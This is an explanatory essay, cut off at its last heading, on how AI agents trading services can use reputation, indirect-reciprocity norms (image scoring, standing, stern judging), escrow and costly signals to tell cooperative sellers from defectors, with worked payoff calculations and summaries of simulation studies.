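# Reputation and signalling among AI agents: how agents tell cooperative partners from likely defectors

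## The problem of choosing whom to trust

An agent's reputation is what others believe about its likely conduct, based on its record or on what they have heard. A signal is an act or message from which others infer something they cannot see about an agent, such as whether it means to keep a bargain. Biologists, economists and psychologists have long studied both because they bear on a problem for anyone who deals with strangers, some of whom keep their side of a bargain while others take what they can and leave.

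AI agents now face the same problem. Agents that run on large language models (programs that learn from text to produce text, and can also choose actions this way) buy data and services from one another. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin, Leibo and colleagues, 2025) describes an emerging economic layer in which such agents trade faster, and on a larger scale, than people can directly oversee.

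### Paying an unknown seller

Suppose a software agent wants to buy weather records from a seller it has never dealt with, and the seller wants payment before delivering them. Purchases work roughly this way over x402, an open standard that lets a program pay for a web request in cryptocurrency. *A402* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps. The seller answers a request with a price. The buyer signs a payment and sends it back, and an intermediary called a facilitator checks it. The seller then does the work, or merely reports having done it, and the facilitator submits the payment to a blockchain, a shared public ledger. The seller sends the result only after the ledger confirms the payment.

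No step in that sequence verifies the work, so a dishonest seller can keep the money and send nothing. The seller also takes a risk, because it starts work before the payment is final. Li and colleagues count more than 100 million x402 payments in the protocol's first seven months, worth $24 million in total. The average payment was therefore about 24 cents, too little to justify going to court.

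The buyer could insist on a safer form of payment. Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad (2026), in *Agentic Settlement Protocol*, point out that nobody can reverse a payment under the basic x402 scheme, and that the scheme cannot place a hold on the money that lapses if the seller fails to deliver. They work for a company that runs an alternative, an escrow in which a contract on the ledger holds the money until the seller has delivered. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) describes a similar escrow that some agents on a deployed network already use, which pays the seller in a separate later step and returns the money to the buyer if the job fails or expires.

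Escrow reduces the problem of choosing whom to trust, but someone still has to decide whether the seller delivered. In the design by Mohammadkhani and colleagues, the escrow operator decides. They acknowledge that if the operator releases the money too early, the buyer can rely only on the refund procedure and a challenge period. Li and colleagues propose tamper-resistant hardware that completes the payment only if the service has run and the result has arrived. The buyer must still trust the hardware's maker, and proof that a program ran does not show that its answer was good. Where such gaps remain, the buyer has to judge whether to trust the other party.

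### Why refusing pays

Once the buyer has paid, the seller must decide whether to do the work, which costs it something but is worth more than that to the buyer. Game theorists study this choice as the donation game, in which a donor can give a recipient a benefit *b* at a cost *c* to itself. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* (2021) states the condition on these values as 0 < *c* < *b*. A donor cooperates if it provides the benefit and defects if it does not.

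Take *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, and let two agents each be the donor to the other at the same moment. The game is now a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Each agent's own payoff depends on both choices:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2 | −1 |
| **Agent defects** | 3 | 0 |

Nowak (2006), in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, writes the same four entries in general form as *b* − *c*, −*c*, *b* and 0. Defecting earns 3 instead of 2 if the partner cooperates, and 0 instead of −1 if the partner defects. Either way, defecting earns 1 more, which is the cost saved. But if both agents reason this way, each gets 0 instead of the 2 they would get if both cooperated.

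Recognising a cooperative partner is not enough to make an agent cooperate. As the table shows, an agent that is certain its partner will cooperate still does better by defecting if the two meet only once and nobody else ever finds out. Information about partners starts to matter when agents use it to decide whom to help.

The same arithmetic holds for a whole population. If a fraction *x* of agents always cooperate, the rest always defect, and partners meet at random, a cooperator earns 3*x* − 1 per meeting on average and a defector earns 3*x*. When 80 per cent cooperate, a cooperator earns 1.4 and a defector 2.4. The average across all agents is 2*x*, here 1.6, so the population does better the more cooperators it has. But agents that copy whoever earns most will copy the defectors, and the average will fall toward zero.

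### Meeting the same partner again

The oldest remedy is direct reciprocity, which means helping those who have helped you. Suppose that after each round, the same two agents play another with probability *w*. An agent playing tit-for-tat cooperates first, then copies its partner's last move. Two tit-for-tat players each earn 2 per round, and the expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − *w*), so each expects 2/(1 − *w*) in total. An agent that always defects against a tit-for-tat player gets 3 in the first round and nothing afterwards. Cooperating is therefore better when 2/(1 − *w*) > 3, or *w* > 1/3. In general, *w* must exceed *c*/*b*.

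Defection yields more than cooperation when a purchase is unlikely to be repeated. If the chance of a second meeting is one in ten, the cooperator expects a payoff of about 2.2, while the defector gets 3. *Social Closure and the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* identifies further practical obstacles in medium-sized and large populations: direct reciprocity demands perfect recall of the last encounter, partners misread each other's behaviour, and nobody can keep up relations with everyone. Under tit-for-tat, a single cooperative act misread as defection can set off a long exchange of real defections. Software can store every past exchange, so recall is probably less of a problem for it than for people, but even a complete memory doesn't help a buyer judge a seller it has never met.

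### Repayment by third parties

In indirect reciprocity, an agent helps those who have helped others, and third parties, rather than the recipient, repay the help. *Evolution of indirect reciprocity by image scoring* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1998) describes a model in which the same two individuals never need to meet again, yet natural selection could still favour those who direct their help toward past helpers. One encounter can be enough to make helping worthwhile, provided that news of it reliably reaches the agent's future partners.

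Let *q* be the probability that an agent knows the reputation of whoever it meets. Suppose agents refuse to help anyone they know to be a defector and help everybody else. Among themselves they earn 2 per meeting. A defector among them earns 3 only from partners who do not know its reputation, so it averages 3(1 − *q*). The helpers do better when 2 > 3(1 − *q*), which means *q* must be above 1/3, or *c*/*b* in general. This is the same threshold as for repeated meetings, with knowledge of reputation taking the place of repetition.

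This calculation assumes that the news is true and that everybody agrees on what counts as bad conduct. An assessment rule defines this by turning an observed action into a good or bad reputation. The literature often calls this rule a social norm, though some authors use that term for the assessment rule together with the rule for acting on reputations. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024) notes that an agent needs both a way to model reputation and a way to choose actions based on it.

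The obvious assessment rule gives an agent a good mark for helping and a bad mark for refusing. As *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* explains, an agent under this rule damages its own reputation if it refuses a known defector, but weakens the discrimination that the scheme depends on if it helps one. The calculation above avoids this problem only because it assumes that refusing does helpers no harm. Other rules, including the one Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006) describe in *Stern-Judging*, count such a refusal as justified defection and do not penalize it. To apply these rules, an observer needs second-order information, meaning the recipient's reputation as well as what the agent did.

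Agents in these models are assigned partners, but with partner choice they decide for themselves whom to deal with and whom to leave. A buyer that doubts one seller can buy from another, and the first seller loses the sale. *Gossip and competitive altruism support cooperation in a Public Good game* describes the result as a market for cooperators, in which a good reputation is a long-term investment because cooperators compete to partner with one another and leave defectors behind. Agents in such a market need a way to compare strangers. *ERC-8004*, a draft technical standard (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), proposes public registries to let software agents choose one another "without pre-existing trust".

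### Acts, reports and statements

The buyer in the opening case could learn about its seller in several ways, and they differ in how the information can go wrong.

A buyer could watch what the seller does. Observed acts are the hardest evidence to fake, but the observer often sees less than it seems. A payment ledger contains proof that a buyer paid, but it doesn't record delivery unless somebody enters it. The escrow design by Mohammadkhani and colleagues adds a signed receipt, which is a report of delivery rather than an observation of it. They note that the receipt establishes only what the seller's booking system reported, so it does not prove that the seller supplied anything.

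Researchers use "gossip" neutrally to mean reports that one agent gives others about a third agent's conduct. *Gossip in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* treats gossip and direct experience as the two ways reputations spread, and gossip is the one that reaches people who were not there. *Dynamical Models Explaining Social Balance and Evolution of Cooperation* gives the example of Bob, who wants to know whether to cooperate with John and asks Alice. Bob wants to hear whether John cooperated with Alice, since whether Alice cooperated with John tells him little. Studies of real gossip find that it is often about what others did and less about what the speaker thinks of them. A report of conduct lets the listener apply its own assessment rule, whereas a bare verdict such as "avoid this seller" leaves the listener relying on the speaker's rule, along with any mistake or grudge.

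The buyer can also consider what the seller says about itself. The seller can promise to deliver, or explain that it refused an earlier customer because that customer had cheated others. Under a rule that allows justified defection, this explanation would clear the seller if true, so every defector has a reason to offer one. A statement helps the buyer identify a likely defector only if such an agent would not gain by making it too. Messages that require no sacrifice to send and bind nobody are called cheap talk. A costly signal benefits a cooperative agent but would leave a likely defector worse off if it imitated the signal.

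### Disposition and incentive

A seller with a clean record may be an agent that delivers whatever the circumstances, or one that cares only about its own payoff and has worked out that delivering is in its interest. *Gossip and competitive altruism support cooperation in a Public Good game* observes that reputation lets others form expectations about a partner and also gives the partner a motive to behave well. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* treats that motive as central to the theory of indirect reciprocity, in which people learn to cooperate to raise their public standing.

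In the running example, suppose that delivering today raises by *p* the chance that somebody helps the seller later. That help is worth 3 to the seller and delivering costs 1, so a purely self-interested seller delivers when *p* is above 1/3. If *p* is one half while buyers read its record, it delivers every time. On its last day in business *p* is zero, so it takes the money without delivering. A seller with a settled disposition to deliver does so on the last day too. Until then the two sellers have identical records, so a buyer can't tell from the record which kind of seller it has.

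For many purchases, it does not matter whether a seller cooperates by disposition or only to protect its reputation. A buyer who wants 24 cents' worth of data from a seller with thousands of future customers can rely on the seller's incentive to protect its reputation. The difference matters when the next deal is unlike the ones on record because it is much larger, hidden from others, or the last. Evidence about disposition has to come from occasions when the agent could have defected without harming its reputation, and by their nature such occasions seldom enter a public record.

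### What different kinds of evidence can establish

The threshold of 1/3 is mathematically proven for agents who behave as the calculation assumes, but the calculation provides no evidence that any agents do. Actual behaviour can differ from theory. For example, the simple rule that marks every refusal as bad is unstable in the models, yet *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* reports that people in experiments reward those who were generous to others.

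Experiments with people can isolate causes because the experimenter controls who learns what about whom, but they have left some basic questions open. *Helping in humans and other animals* finds mixed evidence on whether people judge others by the rules that theory identifies as stable, and little evidence of indirect reciprocity outside the laboratory. It argues that one prominent field study showed only that people care about their reputation. Indirect reciprocity also requires third parties to reward people who have good reputations. Applying results about people, who each have a body and a single name, to software agents requires further argument.

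Simulations can show that cooperation can arise among agents that learn from their payoffs, without anyone programming it in. The result depends on the payoffs and learning method the researcher chose. Experiments with language models use agents closer to those that now trade. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, for instance, has language models play the donation game over many generations. These experiments show how particular models acted under particular instructions, usually for points. A newer model or a reworded prompt may produce different behavior, and a model's training text may have described the game.

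Records from deployed systems cover real agents with real money at stake. But nobody assigned those agents to conditions at random, so it is hard to tell whether good scores cause good conduct, and the records include only what the system logged. Payment records can also be misleading. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* examines a network in which an agent that sells through escrow receives its money at a different address from the one it declares for direct payment, so an observer who counted only payments to declared addresses would miss those sales.

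## Theory: rules for judging what others do

### When a public record makes helping pay

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) works out when it is in an agent's interest to help, assuming every agent can look up everything any other agent has ever done. In the paper's version of the donation game, agents never meet the same partner twice, and each agent alternates between donor and recipient from round to round. A payoff one round away counts for γ times its face value, a payoff two rounds away for γ², and so on. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1 and is higher for more patient agents. It can also stand for the chance that the next round takes place.

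One strategy that supports cooperation here is grim trigger: help as long as nobody has ever defected, and never help again once anybody has. If everyone follows it, a donor pays *c* now, receives *b* in the next round, pays *c* in the round after that, and so on. In present value, that stream is worth

−*c* + γ*b* − γ²*c* + γ³*b* − … = (γ*b* − *c*)/(1 − γ²).

A donor that defects loses nothing now, but all help stops afterwards, so its total is 0. Helping is at least as good as defecting when γ ≥ *c*/*b*. With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, the threshold is 1/3. An agent with γ = 0.9 values continued cooperation at about 8.9, while one with γ = 0.2 values it at about −0.4 and does better by defecting.

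This result requires that another round always be possible. Suppose everyone knows that the game ends after round 100. The donor in round 100 has no future payoff to protect, so it defects. The donor in round 99 can foresee that nobody will help it in round 100, whatever its record, so it defects too, and the same reasoning runs back to round 1. Zhu and colleagues prove that universal defection is then the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning the only set of strategies that no agent would want to abandon at any point in the game. A perfect public record does not change this. The argument fails when the ending is uncertain, because if each round might lead to another, there is no last round to reason back from.

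Cooperation also fails if only the donor and the recipient see what the donor did. The recipient will never meet that donor again, and the donor's later partners don't know what it did. Defecting therefore saves the donor *c* without changing how it is treated later. The proof assumes that a cheated recipient doesn't respond by refusing to help other agents. It doesn't cover partners who meet repeatedly, for whom direct reciprocity can still work.

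Even with patient agents and a perfect record, universal defection remains an equilibrium. If everyone else refuses to help regardless of the record, a lone helper loses 1 each time and gets nothing back. So when γ ≥ *c*/*b*, cooperation can last once agents expect it of each other, but this condition doesn't explain how a population of defectors would start cooperating.

### Image scoring

Grim trigger punishes everybody for one agent's defection, so it is poorly suited to a market. Nowak and Sigmund's image scoring instead judges each agent separately. In its simplest form, an agent gets a good mark if it helped the last time it was a donor and a bad mark if it refused. Agents called discriminators then help agents with good marks and refuse the rest. The rule needs only first-order information, since it ignores who the recipient was.

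The earlier calculation for strangers gave the condition *q* > *c*/*b*, where *q* is the chance of knowing a partner's reputation. That calculation ignored time, while the condition on γ assumed that everyone knows every agent's record. To combine the two, suppose each new partner learns an agent's record with probability *q*, and helps anyone it doesn't know to be a defector. An agent that always defects still receives help in a fraction 1 − *q* of its turns as recipient, and that help is worth γ(1 − *q*)*b*/(1 − γ²) in total. A helper expects (γ*b* − *c*)/(1 − γ²). Helping is therefore the better choice only if γ*q* ≥ *c*/*b*. If *c*/*b* = 1/3, γ = 0.5 and *q* = 0.6, then γ and *q* are each above 1/3, but their product is only 0.3, so the agent does better by defecting.

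All of this assumes that refusing a defector doesn't harm the refuser, but under image scoring it does. In the running example, with γ = 0.9 and a fully public record, a donor who refuses a known defector saves 1 today but loses 3 next round, which is worth 2.7 today. Helping the defector is therefore better by 1.7. If all donors work this out, they will all help defectors, and nothing will deter defection.

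Zhu and colleagues mention a milder alternative to grim trigger, in which donors refuse only those who have defected before. This rule has the same problem. If the record shows acts without their circumstances, a donor that punishes a defector is itself recorded as one. Grim trigger avoids this only because reputations no longer matter after the first defection.

Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2023), in *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity*, describe how one honest mistake can make cooperation collapse. A discriminator means to help but fails, so its reputation turns bad. The next donor refuses to help it and gets a bad reputation too, then a third donor refuses that one, and so on until cooperation collapses. Leimar and Hammerstein (2001) and Panchanathan and Boyd (2003) raised this kind of objection, and *Social norms and group-bounded indirect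 reciprocity* lists them among the theorists who showed that image scoring cannot keep cooperation stable once errors occur.

One way to sustain cooperation is to keep the scoring rule but let agents choose their partners. In the model in *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, donors may give to anyone in their group, or to nobody. Image scoring produced cycles of cooperation and defection when pairs were random, but almost maximal cooperation when donors chose their partners. This may be the more realistic setting for agents that choose among many sellers, but it doesn't help an agent that has to respond to whoever contacts it.

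### Excusing a justified refusal

The other solution is to change the rule so that it excuses justified defection. Robert Sugden proposed such a rule, called standing, in 1986. As *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* describes it, everyone starts in good standing and loses it by failing to help a recipient in good standing. A donor who refuses to help a recipient who has lost good standing keeps their own. Under stern judging, the rule that Pacheco, Santos and Chalub studied, a donor who helps a bad recipient also becomes bad.

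The table gives the verdict on the donor in all eight possible situations. "Simple standing" is the version of standing that later theorists analysed most. The last column shows where the "leading eight", a family of rules that includes simple standing and stern judging, all agree.

| Donor's reputation | Recipient's reputation | Action | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging | Leading eight |
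|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Helps | Good | Good | Good | Good |
| Good | Good | Refuses | Bad | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Bad | Good | Helps | Good | Good | Good | Good |
| Bad | Good | Refuses | Bad | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Good | Bad | Helps | Good | Good | Bad | Rules differ |
| Good | Bad | Refuses | Bad | Good | Good | Good |
| Bad | Bad | Helps | Good | Good | Bad | Rules differ |
| Bad | Bad | Refuses | Bad | Good | Good | Rules differ |

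All the rules, including image scoring, agree in the top four rows. Helping a good agent earns a donor a good reputation even if its reputation was bad before, so an agent that defected once can recover. Image scoring differs from all the other rules in the row where a good donor refuses to help a bad recipient.

An example with four agents shows how much that one verdict matters. Ada, Ben, Cleo and Dan all start with good reputations. Ada defects once, and the others help only agents with good reputations.

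| Encounter | Under image scoring | Under simple standing |
|---|---|---|
| Ada refuses Ben | Ada turns bad | Ada turns bad |
| Cleo meets Ada and refuses | Cleo turns bad | Cleo stays good |
| Dan meets Cleo | Dan refuses and turns bad | Dan helps and stays good |

Under image scoring, one defection has left three agents with bad reputations after three encounters, and nobody has received help. Under simple standing, only Ada has a bad reputation, and Cleo has received a benefit of 3 from Dan. Cleo also had no reason to hesitate before refusing Ada, since refusing saved 1 without reducing Cleo's later payoffs. Stern judging gives the same verdicts in this example.

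Ohtsuki and Iwasa, in papers of 2004 and 2006, searched systematically for rules that sustain cooperation. They allowed rules to use third-order information, which consists of the donor's act, the recipient's reputation and the donor's own reputation before the act. With two possible verdicts in each of eight situations, there are 2⁸ = 256 assessment rules. A strategy also needs an action rule, which tells a donor whether to help for each of the four combinations of its own reputation and the recipient's. There are 16 action rules, and therefore 4,096 strategies. Ohtsuki and Iwasa found eight that sustain cooperation. These share the five verdicts in the last column of the table, and the other three verdicts can each take either value, which gives 2³ = 8 combinations.

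Under all of the leading eight rules, donors should help good recipients, and good donors should refuse bad ones. Under two of them, a bad donor should help even a bad recipient, because doing so restores the donor's good reputation. When all information is public, a population following one of these rules cooperates fully and no alternative rule can invade it, as Murase and Hilbe (2023) summarise in *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic and dual reputation updates*. Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, have since characterised every stable rule for public assessment with errors, and their list reproduces the leading eight.

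Stability alone doesn't determine which rule a population will adopt. Pacheco and colleagues let rules compete in an evolutionary model with selection both within and between groups, and stern judging emerged. They attribute its success to its lack of ambiguity, since it punishes without exception but forgives promptly. This lack of ambiguity becomes a weakness when observers disagree about who is good.

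### How one mistake spreads

These results assume public assessment. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* explains that, under this assumption, a central authority assigns the donor a reputation after each interaction, and the whole population adopts it. The authority can make mistakes, which everyone then shares. Under private assessment, each observer keeps its own list of who is good and bad, and two observers with the same rule can reach opposite verdicts on the same act.

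Suppose Cleo helps somebody while Eve and Finn watch. Eve sees this correctly, but Finn mistakes it for a refusal and marks Cleo as bad. Dan, whom both observers consider good, then helps Cleo. Eve still rates Dan as good because she saw him help a good agent, while Finn believes Dan helped a bad one. If Finn uses simple standing, he also keeps Dan as good, and the observers still disagree only about Cleo. If he uses stern judging, he marks Dan as bad, and they now disagree about both agents.

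Suppose instead that Dan shares Finn's mistaken opinion that Cleo is bad and refuses to help. Finn considers the refusal justified, but Eve, who considers Cleo good, marks Dan as bad. This happens under all of the leading eight, because they all condemn refusing a good recipient and excuse a good donor for refusing a bad one. Excusing justified refusals fixed a flaw in image scoring, but it also means that observers who disagree about a recipient can come to disagree about the donor.

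In *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (2018), Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues simulated each of the leading eight competing against two simple strategies, one that always helps and one that always defects, in a population of 50. Helping lowered the helper's payoff by 1 and raised the recipient's by 5. Bystanders saw 90 per cent of interactions, and observers misread 5 per cent of the acts they saw. Agents tended to copy others who earned more, and occasionally tried a strategy at random. The table gives each rule's answers to the three questions on which the leading eight differ, and shows how often agents played it in the long run.

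| Rule | Good donor helps bad | Bad donor helps bad | Bad donor refuses bad | Share of time played |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Good | Good | Bad | 30.0% |
| L2, consistent standing | Bad | Good | Bad | 89.1% |
| L3, simple standing | Good | Good | Good | 0.5% |
| L4 | Good | Bad | Good | 0.1% |
| L5 | Bad | Good | Good | 0.5% |
| L6, stern judging | Bad | Bad | Good | 0.0% |
| L7, staying | Good | Bad | Bad | 24.4% |
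| L8, judging | Bad | Bad | Bad | 50.0% |

The four rules that almost vanished are the ones that give a bad donor a good reputation for refusing a bad recipient. Two defectors who refuse each other can therefore gain good reputations. In a population with equal numbers of defectors, unconditional helpers and followers of one of these rules, followers of simple standing considered defectors good 31 per cent of the time, and followers of stern judging did so 50 per cent of the time. Once defectors had taken over, followers of these rules could hardly ever displace them.

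L8's 50 per cent is misleading, because its followers came to consider everyone bad and helped nobody. L1 and L7 each went through a cycle in which unconditional helpers displaced the rule, defectors displaced the helpers, and the rule returned after a long stretch of defection. Under L7, which Sasaki, Okada and Nakai (2017) call "staying" in *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity*, the observer leaves the donor's reputation unchanged when the recipient is bad.

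Only consistent standing remained competitive, and even then average cooperation rarely rose above 65 per cent. A population in which everyone follows it always recovers from a single disagreement, but may do so too slowly to stop further errors accumulating. Hilbe and colleagues also found that rules differing from it in one entry may invade. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Quantitative social norms favor the evolution of cooperation* summarises earlier work as suggesting that none of the leading eight can stabilise cooperation under private, noisy information. That is somewhat harsher than these figures justify, though not by much if the standard is full cooperation.

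Fujimoto and Ohtsuki later reached a more favourable view of some of the rules. They calculated, for a population that already follows one of the leading eight, whether a few unconditional helpers or defectors could gain a foothold. The answer turned mainly on how observers judge a good donor that helps a bad recipient:

- L1, L3, L4 and L7 approve. Disagreement about the recipient then does no harm when the donor helps, and as errors of assessment become rare, cooperation approaches its maximum. But these rules are too kind to unconditional helpers. With very few errors they are stable only when *b*/*c* lies between 1 and 2.
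- L2 and L5 disapprove, but approve when a bad donor helps a bad recipient. Cooperation settles at about 80 per cent even when errors are rare. In exchange, the rules resist unconditional helpers over a wider range of *b*/*c*.
- L6 and L8 disapprove in both cases. Cooperation is 50 per cent at best. Defectors always invade stern judging, and they invade L8 unless *b*/*c* is very high.

Fujimoto and Ohtsuki found that simple standing can be stable, while agents in Hilbe and colleagues' simulations hardly ever played it, partly because the two studies tested different things. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki start with a population that follows the rule and test whether it can resist a few intruders. Hilbe and colleagues also let the population fall into universal defection and test whether the rule can restore cooperation. They set the benefit at five times the cost, which is outside the range in which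 simple standing is stable when errors are rare, as is the running example's ratio of 3. In both studies, stern judging, which performs well under public assessment, fails when each observer keeps its own list.

### Repairs for private disagreement

Theorists have proposed several ways to limit the damage. One is to use a graded score. Suppose an observer scores others from 0 to 10 and helps anyone with at least 5. If it misreads one act by an agent with a score of 9, the score drops to 8 and the observer keeps helping, so nobody sees a refusal they might think unjustified. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* finds that such scores can keep indirect reciprocity stable when information is imperfect.

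*Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* identifies a drawback of grading, using a model in which both reputation and the amount of help vary smoothly. If opinions respond only weakly to what observers see, or help responds only weakly to opinions, the population needs a larger benefit relative to cost to recover. Weak responses soften the effect of a misread act, but also that of a real defection. Missing some observations mainly slows recovery and doesn't change whether it happens. The analysis also attributes differences in recovery speed among the leading eight to how they judge a good donor that helps a bad recipient, the same judgment Fujimoto and Ohtsuki found decisive.

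Observers could instead take the donor's perspective. When Dan refuses to help Cleo, Eve would excuse him if he believed Cleo was bad, even though she thinks well of Cleo herself. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki list this kind of empathy among the special settings in which earlier models maintained cooperation under private assessment. It requires Eve to know what Dan believed. If she has to ask him, a defector can give the same answer as an honest agent with a mistaken belief.

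A shared institution, such as a registry that issues one verdict on each agent, would make assessment public again, so the favourable results for the leading eight would apply. *Artificial Agents Mitigate the Punishment Dilemma of Indirect Reciprocity* (Pires and Santos, 2025) compares public and private assessment. When agents shared reputations, cooperation rose as the benefit grew relative to the cost. When they kept private ones, it stayed close to zero under every rule tested except image scoring. But agents have to adopt the institution's verdict, not just see the same evidence. Hilbe and colleagues point out that users of online platforms often see the same information and still weigh it differently. And if the institution makes a mistake, there are no independent opinions left to correct it.

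An observer could also wait for several acts before changing its judgement of an agent. If the agent helps three times and the observer goes by the majority, the observer reaches the wrong conclusion only by misreading at least two of the acts. At Hilbe's error rate of 5 per cent, this happens about 0.7 per cent of the time. How much this helps probably depends on how far the rule spreads each mistake through the population. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki's results suggest that with fewer errors, cooperation would come close to 100 per cent under simple standing, but would stay near 80 per cent under consistent standing and would not rise above 50 per cent under stern judging.

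### Artificial agents in a mixed population

Pires and Santos consider a different remedy. They ask whether an artificial agent that deals with many members of a human population could help people tell defectors from those who refuse to cooperate for good reason. They call the problem the punishment dilemma. When opinions of the recipient differ, a refusal meant as punishment looks like defection to anyone who thinks well of the recipient, and the punisher gets punished in turn.

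The model contains 100 adaptive agents, which stand in for people and tend to copy strategies that earn more. Each can always help, always defect, or decide based on the recipient's reputation. A fraction τ of their interactions is with the artificial agent. Its strategy never changes, and nobody copies it. The artificial agent may represent many copies of a program, provided they all share the same opinions. Donors who intend to help fail to do so 1 per cent of the time, and observers misremember a reputation 1 per cent of the time.

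Pires and Santos tested image scoring, simple standing, stern judging and shunning, a harsher rule under which a donor earns a good reputation only by helping a good recipient. Image scoring, which theorists had set aside for its flaws under public assessment, did best without the artificial agent, though cooperation still stayed below 65 per cent. Under image scoring, a donor's reputation does not depend on the recipient's, so disagreement about one agent cannot spread to the next.

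An artificial agent that helped the good and refused the bad raised cooperation under all four rules. Under image scoring and simple standing, it needed to take part in only a small share of interactions. Under stern judging and shunning, cooperation changed little until that share passed a higher threshold, then jumped to nearly universal. The artificial agent bases its opinions on its own dealings with people, whereas people mostly observe interactions they aren't part of. The agent is therefore better at identifying defectors, so its help goes to cooperators and raises their earnings. People's opinions of cooperators and defectors also move further apart.

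An artificial agent that always helped, by contrast, reduced cooperation under image scoring and simple standing, and in most cases left no cooperation under the other two rules. Pires (2025), in *The Impact of Artificial Agents in Human Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity*, reports the same pattern from an earlier model with public reputations, where agents that helped unconditionally gave people an incentive to defect and agents that always defected could destroy cooperation entirely. Discriminating agents did more for cooperation if people gave artificial agents a fixed good reputation, but a fixed bad one undermined this benefit.

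Whether the artificial agent eases the punishment dilemma depends on the rule people use to judge it. Pires and Santos first assume that people judge a machine by its acts alone, as in image scoring, even if they consider circumstances when judging one another. They base this on research finding that people judge humans mainly by their intentions and machines mainly by what they do. Under that assumption, disagreement among people fell under simple standing and stern judging. It rose under shunning, but only because almost everyone had previously agreed that everyone was bad. When people applied stern judging to the machine as well, disagreement stayed at its maximum however often they dealt with it. Cooperation could still increase because the machine's help continued to reward cooperators, but people were no better at recognising a justified refusal.

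Success also changed what people did. Under simple standing with *b*/*c* = 3, a population of only defectors became mostly unconditional helpers, with a minority that still discriminated. Pires and Santos interpret this as people delegating to the machine the job of refusing defectors. Such a population depends on the machine, because unconditional helpers also help defectors, who give no help themselves.

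No people took part, so the model shows what could happen if people learned and judged as it assumes. Its results also depend heavily on the artificial agents' shared memory. If one copy misjudges somebody, all of them do, but they never contradict each other. Agents that belong to rival companies and keep separate records could disagree like any other observers, and the model gives no reason to expect them to bring opinions closer together.

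## Theory: when a signal separates cooperators from defectors

### How much a good record proves

An observer can treat an agent's acts as evidence and estimate how likely the agent is to be a cooperator, instead of judging each act good or bad. Suppose half of all sellers are cooperators, who try to deliver every order but succeed 95 per cent of the time. The other half are defectors, who deliver 60 per cent of the time to pass as cooperators. Out of 100 sellers of each type, 95 cooperators and 60 defectors deliver a given order. A seller that delivers is therefore a cooperator with probability 95/155, or about 61 per cent.

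Each further delivery multiplies the odds by 95/60, or about 1.58. After five deliveries the odds are roughly 10 to 1, a probability of about 91 per cent. A failure changes the odds much more, because defectors fail eight times as often as cooperators. After five deliveries and one failure, the probability is only 55 per cent.

How much evidence a buyer needs depends on the deal and on the buyer's starting estimate that the seller is a cooperator. Suppose the buyer must pay 100 in advance for goods worth 120, and it expects any defector to keep the money on an order this large. The order is worth 98 to the buyer on average after four deliveries and 104 after five, so it is worth placing only after the fifth. If one seller in ten is a cooperator, five deliveries raise the estimate to only 53 per cent.

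If defectors also deliver 95 per cent of the time, each delivery multiplies the odds by 1, and the estimate stays at 50 per cent however long the record gets.

Five deliveries by a software agent may be weaker evidence than five independent observations. If the program always answers the same request in the same way, repeating the request adds little to what the first delivery showed. The operator can also replace the program but keep its name, and the record then describes an agent that no longer exists.

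### Signals that defectors cannot afford

How often defectors imitate cooperators depends on what imitation costs and what it earns them. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, worked out the basic condition for employers who cannot see how productive applicants are before hiring them. Applicants enter the market too seldom to build a reputation for honest reporting, so employers look at something costly, such as education. Applied to trust, the condition is:

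cost to a cooperator < value of being trusted < cost to a defector

If a signal is worth sending for cooperators but not for defectors, only cooperators send it, and observers can tell the two apart. If it is worth sending for both or for neither, both act the same way and observers learn nothing.

In Spence's example, some applicants produce 1 and others produce 2. Each unit of education costs the less productive applicants 1 and the more productive ones 0.5, and it doesn't change how much they produce. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else, so that the signal raises pay by 1. Getting 1.5 units costs the more productive applicants 0.75, so they get the education and keep 1.25. It would cost the others 1.5, so they go without and keep 1. Employers then find, as they expected, that the applicants with the education produce 2 and the rest produce 1.

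Any requirement between 1 and 2 units works equally well, so the theory doesn't predict which one a market will settle on. Signalling can also leave everyone worse off. If applicants are split evenly between the two types and nobody can signal, employers pay everyone the average of 1.5, which is more than either group keeps in the example.

Among software agents, there is no obvious reason for a signal to cost cooperators less than defectors. An honest agent and one instructed to cheat pay the same for computing power, registration and a polished description. Spence distinguishes signals, which people can change, from indices, which are fixed attributes such as age. Strangers can see few fixed attributes of a program, since its operator can change its name or description at will.

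A deposit avoids this problem by tying the cost to what the seller does. Suppose being trusted with an order is worth 10 to a seller, and an escrow holds 20 of the seller's money, which the seller loses if it fails to deliver. A cooperator that fails 5 per cent of the time expects to lose 1, while a defector that plans to keep the payment expects to lose 20. If the deposit is only 5, the defector still gains 5 by posting it, so the buyer can't use the deposit to distinguish the two. Even a large deposit is evidence only of what the seller plans to do with this order.

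A signal can burden its sender without being honest. Cronk, who applies signalling theory to human behaviour, points out that some honest signals place little burden on the sender and that some of the burdens signallers bear do nothing to keep them honest.

### Helping as a signal, and the freedom to choose partners

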